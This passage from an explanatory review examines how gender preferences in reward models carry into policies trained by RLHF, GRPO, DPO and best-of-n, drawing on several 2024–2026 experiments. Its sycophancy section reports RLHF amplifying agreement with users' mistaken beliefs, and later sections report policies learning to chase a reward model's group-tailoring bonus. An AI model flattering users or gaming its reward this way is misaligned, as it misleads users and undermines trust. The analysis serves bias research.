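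Real answers also differ in quality, which weakens the effect considerably. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and "she" adds 0.24. The quality gap between one "she" answer and one "he" answer then has a standard deviation of 2√2 = 2.83, so the "she" answer scores higher only 53 percent of the time. If the model draws both answers at random, half the pairs contain the same pronoun twice, and the higher-scoring answer contains "she" just under 52 percent of the time instead of 75. The best of 16 answers would contain "she" only about 55 percent of the time.

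The formula for the ideal policy seems to avoid this dilution, because if quality varies equally among "she" and "he" answers, the odds still change by exp(margin/β), however large the variation. But the formula assumes that the policy improves quality as much as β allows. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the ideal policy's average score is s²/β above the starting model's. With s = 2 and β = 0.1, that is 40 points, or 20 standard deviations, and the starting model would essentially never write an answer that good.

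A policy whose average score has risen by one standard deviation has moved about as far as the ideal policy for β = 2. By then, a margin of 0.24 in favor of "she" has raised its share from 50 to 53 percent, and after a rise of two standard deviations the share is 56 percent. A policy's score can therefore rise a lot while its use of pronouns hardly changes.

### When the average margin points the wrong way

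Answers with "she" and answers with "he" may also differ in how much their scores vary. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that under weak optimisation, the group of answers with the higher average score becomes more common. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with extremely high scores can make the other group more common instead.

In an invented example, "she" answers score 0.24 points higher on average than "he" answers, but their scores vary less, with a standard deviation of 2.0 compared with 2.2. The starting model writes both equally often. The ideal policy writes "she" in 51 percent of answers at β = 4, but "he" in about 54 percent at β = 1, because more of the highest-scoring answers contain "he". A minimal pair would not reveal this, since it compares two versions of one text rather than the full range of answers the policy writes.

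The proof applies to any feature of an answer, but the paper's experiments concern sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common as n grew, and on the others it made agreement less common.

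This supports the idea that a reward model's scores shape the trained model's behaviour, particularly because the researchers measured the score gaps on a different model's answers. However, agreeing with a mistake and correcting it are very different answers, so the result doesn't show that a difference of one pronoun is large enough to have a similar effect.

### The policy has to write both versions

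Shapira and colleagues also give an exact expression for how much more common a feature becomes, which includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting model produces the feature. This factor is largest at 50 percent and falls to zero when the model always or never produces the feature. With a margin of 0.1 and β = 0.1, a feature that starts at 50 percent rises to 73 percent, but one that starts at 1 percent rises only to 2.7 percent.

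Many prompts leave no choice of pronoun. If a user asks for a birthday message for a sister, nearly every sensible answer that uses a gendered pronoun will use "she", whatever the reward model prefers in ambiguous sentences. Much of what people ask chatbots, such as how to fix a spreadsheet formula, needs no gendered words.

Rare variants also cause a problem in training, because the reward model can only score answers that the policy writes. If the policy uses "she" in 1 percent of its answers to a prompt, about 85 percent of groups of 16 answers will contain no "she" answer. In those groups, GRPO cannot compare "he" answers with "she" answers, so the pronoun preference cannot affect the update.

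Similarly, Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on labels can learn a gap between answers with the feature and answers without it only from comparisons that pair one of each. How strongly people prefer an answer matters as well as how often they choose it. Suppose people prefer the "she" answer 60 percent of the time in nine tenths of such pairs, but only 1 percent of the time in the remaining tenth. "She" then wins 54 percent of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so a reward model that fits these choices perfectly scores "she" answers slightly lower on average.

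### What GRPO cancels and what it keeps

In GRPO, a constant tied to the prompt cancels, but a preference among the answers to that prompt remains, as the own-prompt bonus does.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can make a tiny preference count as much as a large one. For example, a group might contain 16 answers that are identical except that half use "she" and half use "he". If the reward model scores the "she" answers 0.1 higher, they are 0.05 above the average, and the standard deviation is also 0.05. After division, the "she" answers get about +1 and the "he" answers about −1.

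If "she" scores only 0.001 higher, the result is nearly the same. Demir and colleagues add 0.0001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so with their settings the "she" responses would get +0.83 and the others −0.83. Making the margin one hundredth the size reduces these values by only about a sixth. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation without such an addition keeps only the sign of the difference.

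The same division shrinks the preference when answers vary in quality. With a standard deviation of 2 and a margin of 0.24, "she" and "he" answers are 0.12 apart on average, compared with 2 in the group of otherwise identical answers. A pronoun preference should therefore influence short, formulaic answers most and long ones much less, because long answers differ in many other ways.

Division also enlarges noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that prompts with little variation in reward get disproportionately noisy updates, and *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generators, where similar images get almost identical scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of a language model's answers when a Bradley–Terry reward model scored them.

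The pronoun margins of InternLM2-7B and Eurus-RM-7B are about as small as the models' numerical noise, and GRPO would enlarge both. Much of the random noise averages out over thousands of updates because it favours "she" in some groups and "he" in others. But a consistent preference can add up, even if it is hard to see in any single group, because it pushes in the same direction each time.

The percentages from the exponential formula do not apply exactly to GRPO. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO settles on a policy that combines the starting model and the rewards differently from standard RLHF. The two methods become similar if developers leave out the division and use the ordinary KL penalty.

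### Why a policy can be more one-sided than people

Even a reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly can produce a policy more one-sided than those people. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) first consider training without a penalty. If 51 percent of people prefer one of two answers, that answer gets a slightly higher score, and a policy that only maximises the score will always give it, even though 49 percent prefer the other.

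With a KL penalty, the outcome depends on the penalty's strength, β, and on the starting model. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a "she" answer to an otherwise identical "he" answer. A perfect Bradley–Terry reward model scores the "she" answer ln(60/40) = 0.41 higher. The table shows how often the optimal policy then chooses "she" over "he".

| Starting share of "she" | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
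|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

Only the top left cell matches people's choices. Xiao and colleagues show that a match in general requires β = 1 and a starting model that gives every answer the same probability, which no real language model does. A smaller β makes the policy exaggerate the majority's preference. If the starting model favours "he", the policy can keep favouring "he" even when most people prefer "she".

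In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the starting model gives one answer a probability near 0 or 1 relative to the other, and the reward hardly matters. Replacing the KL penalty with another from the same mathematical family does not remove the dependence on the starting model. Stopping training early only reduces the bias, because the model being trained is still moving towards a biased target.

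The researchers drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to see whether such extreme starting points occur. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length explains part of the gap in probability, since every extra word makes an answer less probable. "She" and "he" versions of one sentence have the same length, so their starting odds are probably less extreme. The experiment therefore shows that the conditions for collapse are common between whole answers, but doesn't establish this for pronouns.

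It is also debatable whether a policy should match people's choices. Xiao and colleagues want it to do so only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste. If 60 percent of annotators prefer "she" in a sentence that gives no clue to the person's gender, a policy that matches them by writing "she" 60 percent of the time would still have a gender preference.

### How a neutral reward model can produce a one-sided policy

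A policy can drift towards one pronoun even if the reward model scores both exactly alike. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse idealised training that maximises the average reward. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and aᵢ is its reward minus the average, then

rate of change of ln( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose a policy writes a good answer with "he" 50 percent of the time, a good answer with "she" 30 percent of the time and a bad answer the other 20 percent. Both good answers get a reward of 1 and the bad one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and each good answer is 0.2 above it. The log-odds of "he" against "she" then rise at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04. As the policy learns to avoid bad answers, the more common kind of good answer gains more probability. The drift toward "he" slows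 as bad answers become rarer.

A trained model can also come to favor one answer by chance. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model of GRPO without a KL penalty, the policy eventually converges to a single answer even when several are equally good.

A KL penalty counteracts this drift. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that when two answers score the same, the ideal policy keeps the starting model's odds between them. In the example, the odds of "he" against "she" would stay at 5 to 3. But a penalty as weak as 0.001 may do little to prevent drift during a training run of ordinary length. So if a chatbot uses "he" more often after RLHF, that doesn't prove its reward model prefers "he".

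### Predictions that experiments can test

The clearest test would start from one language model and one reward model, and add a known bonus to every answer that contains "she". Researchers could then train several policies with different bonuses, including negative ones and zero, and repeat each run with different random seeds. The theory makes these predictions:

- Reversing the bonus should reverse its effect on the policy, measured against the runs with no bonus. Those runs show how much the policy changes because of drift and the reward model's original preference.
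- Halving β should increase the effect in standard RLHF, and should double it in log-odds if training gets close to the ideal policy. In best-of-n sampling, the effect should grow with n.
- The share of "she" should change most on prompts where the starting model already uses both pronouns, and hardly at all where the question determines the gender.
- Adding a constant to every score under prompts that mention a man should make no difference to GRPO beyond chance variation.
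- Under GRPO, a small bonus should have more effect on one-sentence answers than on long ones. This contrast should shrink in Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as what separates these training methods.

A further experiment could train a policy against the reward model without any added bonus and check whether the reward model's margins predict which prompts the policy answers differently after training. Researchers would measure the margins both on minimal pairs and on answers the policy writes itself. If only the margins on the policy's own answers predicted the changes, a reward model's WinoGender result would be a poor guide to what a policy learns from it.

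## What happened when models were trained against gender-sensitive rewards?

In two experiments from 2026, researchers trained language models on gender-sensitive rewards and then measured how the models treated women and men. One team planted a gender bias in the preference data and traced it into the policy. The other used GRPO to train a policy against an unmodified public reward model. Planting the bias gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, but the first team used a simpler training method than ordinary RLHF. The GRPO experiment is more realistic, but every run used the same reward model, which makes the cause of its results harder to establish.

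### Planting a bias in the labels

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used a task in which a language model reads a description of a person and recommends one of two job openings. One opening is in an occupation where women hold at least 90 percent of the jobs, and the other is in an occupation where they hold at most 10 percent. Each description has two versions, which differ only in whether the name and pronouns are a woman's or a man's.

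A recommendation counts as stereotypical if a woman gets the mostly female job or a man gets the mostly male one. A model that ignores the name recommends the same job both times, so exactly half of its recommendations are stereotypical. (A score of 50 percent doesn't prove that a model ignores names, since it could follow stereotypes in some cases and reverse them in equally many others.)

The researchers ran the whole procedure separately for three language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B:

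1. The language model wrote one answer recommending each job, then picked the better answer. Its guide was the constitution for Claude, a public document that sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave. With 200 cases and two names per case, this gave 400 labelled pairs.
2. The researchers took every label that went against the stereotype and flipped it with probability q.
3. They fine-tuned five existing reward models on the resulting labels. Three were Skywork models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, one was a 27-billion-parameter model based on Gemma 2, and one was a much smaller and older model, DeBERTa.
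4. Each reward model chose between two ready-made answers for 1,000 new cases, again with both names. The researchers fine-tuned the language model on the 2,000 chosen answers, along with 210 general examples to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

Between 52 and 58 percent of the labels already matched the stereotype before any flipping, depending on the language model. If that share is s, flipping raises it on average to

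s + (1 − s) · q

which gives these shares:

| q | Stereotypical labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52–58% |
| 0.2 | 62–66% |
| 0.4 | 71–75% |
| 0.6 | 81–83% |
| 0.8 | 90–92% |
| 1 | 100% |

### What reached the policy

The bias passed from the labels through the reward models into the policies. On 200 new hiring cases, GPT-OSS made substantially more stereotypical recommendations as q increased, and Gemma and Qwen showed a similar pattern.

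Each language model was trained with the same prompts, available answers and settings at every q, so any systematic difference between its policies must come from the answers the reward models chose. Gaebler and colleagues trained only one policy per setting, so their confidence intervals don't include the variation between training runs. But the rise with q appears in three language models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

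The bias also spread to film recommendations, which the fine-tuning data didn't include. The researchers used film ratings to find 100 films that women rated higher relative to men and 100 with the opposite pattern, and paired them by overall rating. They then asked each policy which of two films to suggest to a friend, giving only the friend's name. Policies trained on more biased hiring choices more often picked the film that matched the friend's gender. They had apparently learned to rely more on gender in general.

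The film test is better evidence that the gender preference spread than that it is harmful. The ratings do differ by gender, so a name is slightly relevant to guessing what a friend would probably enjoy when nothing else is known about them. In the hiring task, the description gives the model better information than the name.

A developer could easily miss this change, because a policy trained on heavily biased labels could look as capable as one trained on the original labels. When the researchers tested the policies on general knowledge and instruction following, the scores did not consistently decline as the bias increased.

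The experiment flipped labels only towards the stereotype. The theory predicts that flipping them the other way would make recommendations less stereotypical, and confirming this would have further strengthened the case for transmission.

### Why a written rubric passed on so little

Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a different kind of reward model to the biased labels. It is based on a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model scores separately. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the constitution into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. The experiments used 89 of them, mostly those on which answers differed enough to be informative. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores:

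reward = w₁ · score₁ + w₂ · score₂ + … + w₈₉ · score₈₉

The labels determine only the weights. They can't add a new criterion such as "recommends traditional jobs to women".

When this reward model chose the answers for fine-tuning, the share of stereotypical recommendations changed little as q increased, even at q = 1, where every hiring label matched the stereotype.

The way the rubric measures discrimination helps explain this. The grader removes the person's name and other signs of gender from the prompt, obtains a fresh answer and scores how far the original answer departs from it. A score of 0 means no meaningful difference, and 3 means that the overall recommendation changed. In an invented example, the answer without a name recommends a job as an electrician over one as a dental hygienist. The four possible answers then get these discrimination scores:

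| Person | Recommends electrician | Recommends dental hygienist | Answer favoured by a stereotypical label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley | 0 | 3 | Dental hygienist |
| Michael | 0 | 3 | Electrician |

A positive weight on this criterion favours the dental hygienist job for both people, which fits only Ashley's label, and a negative weight favours the electrician job for both, which fits only Michael's. No weight fits both labels, because the score measures how much the recommendation changed but not whether the change followed a stereotype. A neural reward model can fit both because it takes the name and the job together as input and can learn which combinations the labels favour.

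Other criteria could still introduce some bias. The language model that grades the answers receives the person's name and might rate a stereotypical recommendation as more considerate of the person's situation. A positive weight on that criterion would reward stereotypes indirectly. The results suggest this effect was small here.

One version of the rubric also required good behaviours to have weights of zero or more and bad behaviours to have weights of zero or less. The version without this requirement was about as stable, which supports the idea that the choice of criteria blocks most of the bias.

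The rubric had an advantage in its training data, though. The neural reward models were fine-tuned only on the 400 hiring pairs, while the rubric's weights were fitted to 200 of those pairs and 600 unaltered rankings from tasks on politics, harmful requests and feedback on users' work. Those rankings could have kept the weights stable even without the restriction on what the rubric can represent. Training both kinds of reward model on the same data would show how much the added rankings and the restriction each contribute.

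Stability also doesn't show that the rubric picks suitable jobs, because a reward that chose between the two answers almost at random would pass on little bias too.

### How close was this to ordinary RLHF?

In this study, the reward models selected answers once from a fixed pool, and the language model then learned to imitate those selections. In ordinary RLHF, the language model learns from answers it writes during training. Gaebler and colleagues point out that their method isolates the effect of changing the reward but leaves open what would happen under reinforcement learning on the model's own answers.

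The fixed pool made transmission easier because it always contained one answer for each job. The researchers had explicitly asked for both, since repeated sampling often produced little variation. Under GRPO, a policy that almost always recommended the same job would rarely produce both options.

Choosing the higher-scoring answer, as in best-of-n sampling, can also exaggerate a preference. At q = 0.2, roughly 64 percent of the labels are stereotypical, but a reward model that learned only this overall tendency would choose the stereotypical answer every time. The actual reward models also respond to how well a job suits the person, so their choices are less extreme.

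On the other hand, reinforcement learning could amplify a bias in ways this method can't. The policy gets new rewards for its own answers over many updates, so a small shift towards stereotypical answers can be followed by further shifts. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences would matter more.

The planted bias was also unusually direct. It determined which job a person should get, while many reward-model tests concern a pronoun or a difference in tone. The result shows that a gender preference in labels can reach a policy through a neural reward model, but not how much of a far weaker preference, such as a slightly higher score for "he", would get through.

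### Training against a public reward model

Demir and colleagues trained a policy against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B without planting any bias. This reward model scored identical answers higher under male prompts and gave an own-prompt bonus of about 0.15 points for gender. For race, it showed a similar advantage for white prompts and a smaller own-prompt bonus of about 0.09 points.

The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Base, fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts whose training conversations didn't refer to any people, so that it would have as little tendency as possible to treat groups differently. It was then trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using only invariant pairs, in which both versions of the prompt should get the same advice. Each run used three quarters of the data for training and the rest for testing.

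The researchers compared the policy before and after GRPO on several measures:

| Measure | Change after GRPO |
|---|---|
| Reward on prompts that mention no person | Rose |
| DiscrimEval: gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions | Grew |
| Difference Awareness: accuracy when groups should be treated equally | Fell |
| Free text: invariance as rated by AI judges | Fell on all four criteria |
| BBQ: stereotypical answers to ambiguous questions | Fell |

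The reward rose on 725 test prompts such as "What is 5G?", which suggests that the policy became more helpful. But training maximised this same reward, so it isn't an independent measure of helpfulness.

DiscrimEval describes a person and asks for a decision, such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers used 70 scenarios about 30-year-olds and varied only race and gender. For each version they calculated the log-odds of the answer "yes":

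ℓ = ln( P(yes) / P(no) )

The gender gap is the average ℓ for women minus the average ℓ for men, with black and white people weighted equally. If gender doesn't affect a model's ℓ, the gap is zero.

Difference Awareness is a set of multiple-choice questions, some of which call for treating groups differently and some of which don't. The researchers used 1,819 questions, 910 about gender and 909 about race. Accuracy fell on the 698 questions where equal treatment is correct.

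Three AI judges rated free-text answers to the test prompts on four criteria: whether the advice would stay the same for the other group, whether the answer assumed the same ability, whether the tone was neutral, and whether the answer avoided needless comments about race or gender. The judges read one answer at a time and had to imagine the answer for the other group. They gave identical ratings 81 percent of the time on answers from the starting model, but mostly because those ratings were near the top of the scale. Agreement beyond chance was only fair, at 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averages over many answers are more reliable than a single rating.

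For example, when asked about the schooling of a typical male chef, the trained policy described the usual educational route. For a typical female chef, it added that women excel in plant-based cooking and find mentors more easily, citing what looked like a study. In another pair of prompts, a teacher wanted an assignment on visualising political data. The policy justified the assignment by its relevance to technical careers when the student was male, and by the chance to show creativity when the student was female.

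These examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is. A lower rating also doesn't always mean unequal advice, since a needless remark that gender is irrelevant lowers the rating even if both versions of the answer contain it.

BBQ gave the opposite result. The GRPO policy gave fewer stereotypical answers than the starting model when the text didn't contain enough information to answer the question, and it was more accurate when the text did. A developer who relied on BBQ alone would have concluded that GRPO reduced bias.

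The full training set has 1,636 pairs about race and 946 about gender, and the free-text ratings cover both. The decline in those ratings is therefore weaker evidence about gender than it would be in a study of gender alone.

### Did the policy learn what the reward model favoured?

The researchers also tested whether the policy's answers had become more tailored to the person in the prompt. Under the same prompt, they scored the answers written for it and the answers written for the matching prompt about the other group, after swapping words such as "she" and "he" or "black" and "white" in the second set to fit. If the policy treats both groups alike, the two sets should get about the same scores.

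Before GRPO, answers written for the prompt and adapted answers scored almost the same. Afterwards, the answers written for the prompt scored clearly higher for women, men, black people and white people. One of the corrected training methods tested kept this gap between 0.41 and 0.97 points, while ordinary GRPO ended with a larger gap for every group. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, leads of 0.41 and 0.97 points correspond to a 60 and a 73 percent chance of being preferred.

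We would expect this if the policy had learned to earn the own-prompt bonus. Swapping words may account for some of the gap, because it can produce strange text. For example, if an answer for a woman recommends women-led cookery schools, the adapted version recommends men-led ones. But the starting model's answers lost little under the same procedure, so the larger gap after training still shows that the answers had become more specific to each group.

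A second training schedule supports the same conclusion. The researchers added dependent pairs, where the right answer does change with race or gender, and prompts that mention no person. GRPO again lowered accuracy on questions that require equal treatment, but raised it on those that require different treatment. The policy seems to have become more likely to distinguish between groups, whether or not the question required it.

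### Was the reward model the cause?

The reward model gave measurably higher scores to tailored answers before training, and the policy wrote more of them afterwards. The reward model is therefore a plausible cause, but other causes could produce the same result.

The policy may have learned to write more about whatever the prompt contained. The starting model was consistent across groups but not very helpful, and it had been fine-tuned on text about no one in particular. Any training that taught it to write fuller answers might have led it to comment more on race and gender, drawing on associations from pretraining. If so, a reward model with no own-prompt bonus could have had a similar effect.

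The DiscrimEval gap could also grow without any new preference, because it is measured in log-odds. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are 1.0 for a woman and 1.1 for a man. If training makes the policy more confident about every decision and doubles all its log-odds, they become 2.0 and 2.2, and the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.2. Greater confidence can't explain the free-text results, but it makes DiscrimEval weaker evidence that the policy learned a gender preference from the reward model.

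The clearest control would repeat the training with a reward model that doesn't react to gender. The nearest equivalent is a run in which Demir and colleagues averaged two scores for every answer: the usual one, and the score of the gender-swapped or race-swapped answer under the counterpart prompt. Write x and x′ for the two prompts and τ(y) for answer y with the words swapped. The averaged reward is

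½ · [ r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y)) ]

Swapping both the prompt and the answer leaves this sum unchanged. The policy therefore gets no extra reward for giving women and men different advice, as long as the word swap captures everything gendered in the answer. If the reward model's sensitivity to gender were the whole cause, the bias should hardly have grown in this run.

With the averaged reward, the DiscrimEval gap still grew, but more slowly than under ordinary GRPO. With the mixed training data, where only invariant pairs got the averaged reward, the gap ended at the same level as under ordinary GRPO. The reward model's sensitivity to gender therefore probably contributed to the change, but something else did too. Other possible causes include associations from pretraining, drift during training and gendered cues that the word swap missed.

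The result also comes from one reward model and one small language model. The reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested differ even in which pronoun they favour, so a policy trained against another reward model might change differently. Repeating the experiment with several reward models would also help show whether the own-prompt bonus causes the tailoring. The bonus would be a much more convincing explanation if policies trained against reward models with a larger bonus became more tailored.

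### Evidence from images

The effect was stronger in image generators. *Bias at the End of the Score* used reward models to improve images of people. The prompts specified the person's race and gender and an everyday activity such as holding a phone, and none asked for nudity or sexual content. With the reward model PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male ones. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male ones.

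The researchers also started from images of women and of men, using prompts that don't mention gender, such as "a photo of a doctor". When they optimised with the reward model ImageReward, a classifier labelled more than 39 percent of the images that had shown women as showing men. With CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, the figure was more than 26 percent. The classifier relied on CLIP, so the CLIP figure may partly reflect changes that affect the classifier's labels but not how a person would label the images.

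In these tests, the researchers kept the image generator fixed and adjusted the random noise it turns into a picture to raise the reward, so they did not train a policy. This method can change an image step by step in whatever direction raises the reward model's score, whereas GRPO can only favour some of the answers that the policy has already written. Text reward models also learn from different data, and a sexualised image has no close equivalent in the choice between "she" and "he".

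The image results therefore suggest that optimising a general quality score can change how women and men appear in text, even if nobody requests the change. We can't predict from them how large the effect would be in a chatbot or which gender it would favour.

### Image captions and a different reward

An older experiment on image captions is closer to RLHF for chatbots, because it trained a model that writes text and measured gender bias in both the reward and the trained model. In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) studied CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well a caption fits an image. They collected about 92,000 images of women and men with various professions, activities and objects. For each image, they compared two captions that differed only in gender, such as "a woman who is reading" and "a man who is reading".

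Unlike the WinoGender sentences, these pairs have a right answer, because the image shows a woman or a man. For 55 percent of the professions, activities and objects, CLIPScore gave the correct caption the higher score more often for one gender than the other. For example, it was more accurate for women with necklaces and for men with basketballs.

They then trained a captioning model, FIBER, by reinforcement learning, using several rewards. At each step, the model wrote five captions for an image and learned more from those that scored well. With CLIPScore as the reward, the share of captions that gave the wrong gender rose from 6.3 to 6.8 percent on the researchers' own images. The 95 percent intervals, 6.07 to 6.52 and 6.58 to 7.03, don't overlap. The share of professions, activities and objects for which errors differed significantly between women and men also rose, from 58.6 to 61.3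 percent.

Qiu and colleagues compared CLIPScore with another reward, CIDEr, on COCO, a standard set of captioned images. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people, and it had shown no gender bias in their test. Errors rose from 1.4 to 1.6 percent with CLIPScore and fell to 1.2 percent with CIDEr. They conclude that CLIPScore passed its bias on to the captioning model.

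The comparison with CIDEr shows that reinforcement learning doesn't increase gender errors with every reward. The differences on COCO are small, though, and the intervals for 1.4 and 1.6 percent overlap almost completely. CIDEr also isn't a neutral control, because the human captions often state whether the image shows a woman or a man, so CIDEr directly rewards the correct word. CLIPScore could therefore do worse than CIDEr because it gives a weaker signal about gender, even if it treated women and men alike.

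## Can the gender preferences of aligned chatbots be traced to reward models?

So far, the gender preferences of released chatbots cannot be traced to reward models. Many of these chatbots treat women and men differently, and in recent hiring tests the difference usually favours women. But companies keep their reward models private, and a finished chatbot reflects every stage of its training. Open models allow a better test when their developers publish a copy after each stage.

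### The same model at each stage of training

RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, which can raise its bias score even if the model has learned no new preference. In 2022, Anthropic found that early RLHF models associated occupations with genders in much the same way as the underlying language models, but more strongly. An ordinary language model gave similar results at a lower temperature, a sampling setting that makes likely words even likelier. A temperature of T raises the odds between two words to the power 1/T, so a model that writes "he" 70 percent of the time at the normal temperature of 1 writes it 80 percent of the time at 0.6.

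The test's format caused a second problem. The RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as ordinary language models to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. With so few gendered completions, noise could easily dominate the score, so Anthropic had to rewrite the test.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compared four versions of AI2's open model OLMo 3 7B: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO, and a final round of reinforcement learning that rewards automatically checkable answers. Each version wrote stories about people in 15 occupations, from prompts that didn't specify the person's gender. Another language model then classified the gender of each main character.

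The odds of a female character rose at every stage. The third column of the table shows what this would mean for an occupation where the base model wrote about women half the time. The last column shows how much each stage added to the log-odds.

| Stage | Odds relative to base model | Share of women, starting from 50% | Added log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 | 70% | 0.84 |
| DPO | 2.77 | 73% | 0.18 |
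| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 76% | 0.13 |

Nearly three quarters of the shift occurred during SFT, before the model had seen any preference data. The increase during DPO is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for the odds after SFT (1.72 to 3.11) lies entirely within the interval after DPO (1.65 to 4.65).

The jump at SFT may be partly due to a change in prompt. The researchers gave the base model the opening of a story to continue, but told the later versions to write a story. The later stages all used the same prompt, so the small changes between them are easier to interpret.

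The fine-tuning data doesn't obviously explain the jump. Female words are only 7.7 percent more common in it than male words, and its mentions of the 15 occupations mostly refer to men. The answers might still favour women in subtler ways. Developers often have other chatbots write fine-tuning answers, so a model could pick up a preference from another company's chatbot without being trained on that company's reward model. Gadhia and colleagues did not test this.

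The results also depend on the measure. When the prompt stated the person's gender, stories about men became more varied in content after every stage of training, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Stories about women gained only 0.27 after SFT and showed no clear gain over the base model after DPO. But the tone of the stories became less positive for both genders, with a smaller drop for women.

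A preference that comes from preference data can be much easier to trace. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examined a different preference, for harmless options, in larger OLMo models. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, this preference barely changed from the base model through SFT, then jumped at DPO. OLMo 3 32B Think went through the same stages without a jump. Its preference data ranked the quality of reasoning, while the Instruct model's data ranked chat answers. The gender results for OLMo 3 7B show no similar jump.

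*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared the base and finished versions of ten open models from different developers. The models chose which of two applicants to invite to an interview. The researchers changed one applicant's name and graduation date to signal gender, race and age, and presented each pair in both orders.

On average, the finished models were 1.1 percentage points more likely than their base models to favour a woman. Much of this came from Nemotron Nano 3, whose preference for women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points. Without it, the average shift was 0.5 points. That was still statistically significant, but the direction wasn't consistent across models.

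The result was clearer for age, with eight of the ten models becoming less likely to choose older applicants after training. In the OLMo family, where Bone and colleagues could examine the training stages separately, this change came mainly from SFT. Even a consistent difference between a base model and a chatbot can therefore arise without a reward model.

### What DPO did to bias against transgender and non-binary people

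Ovalle and colleagues compared SFT and DPO more directly. They tested four base models in their original form, after SFT, after DPO, and after both. The models continued sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and a classifier judged whether each continuation showed negative regard for the person.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the continuations were negative for transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people than for people with a binary gender identity.

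| Model | Base | SFT only | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

In Pythia 6.9B, DPO on the same preference data narrowed the gap by 3.4 points when training started from the base model and widened it by 3.0 points when training started from the fine-tuned one. A developer could not have predicted the direction of the change from the data alone.

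SFT produced the largest increase in the table, 8.4 points in Llama 13B, and DPO then added only 0.8. Ovalle and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they did not test. Some preference data includes insults or other harmful content so that the preferred answer can demonstrate a refusal. DPO trains the model on both answers, but SFT uses only the preferred one, so the model gets no example of what to avoid.

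The researchers also compared the DPO models' implicit rewards for 15,600 pairs of stigmatising sentences. The sentences in each pair made the same claim, one about a gender-diverse group and the other about a binary group. Seven of the eight models gave the sentence about the gender-diverse group a higher implicit reward in 58 to 92 percent of pairs. The eighth, Pythia 2.8B after SFT and DPO, did so in 51 percent.

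These figures don't show that DPO made stigmatising sentences more common. If DPO makes both sentences in a pair less likely, the one whose probability falls less gets the higher implicit reward.

The implicit reward also predicted poorly what the models wrote. After DPO alone, Pythia 6.9B favoured the sentence about the gender-diverse group in 72 percent of pairs, yet its gap in negative continuations had shrunk. Across the eight DPO models, the rank correlation between this preference and the change in the gap during DPO is about 0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. The two tests use different texts, so their results need not match closely. Still, in DPO the implicit reward comes from the policy's own probabilities. If even this reward predicts the policy's behaviour poorly on a different test, a separate reward model's score on a pronoun test may not predict much either.

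The starting model's biases carried over only weakly. In the Llama models, DPO was somewhat more likely to favour a sentence about a gender-diverse group if the starting model already found it relatively probable, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.21. In the Pythia models, the correlations ranged from −0.01 to −0.37, so if anything, DPO tended to push against the starting model's preferences.

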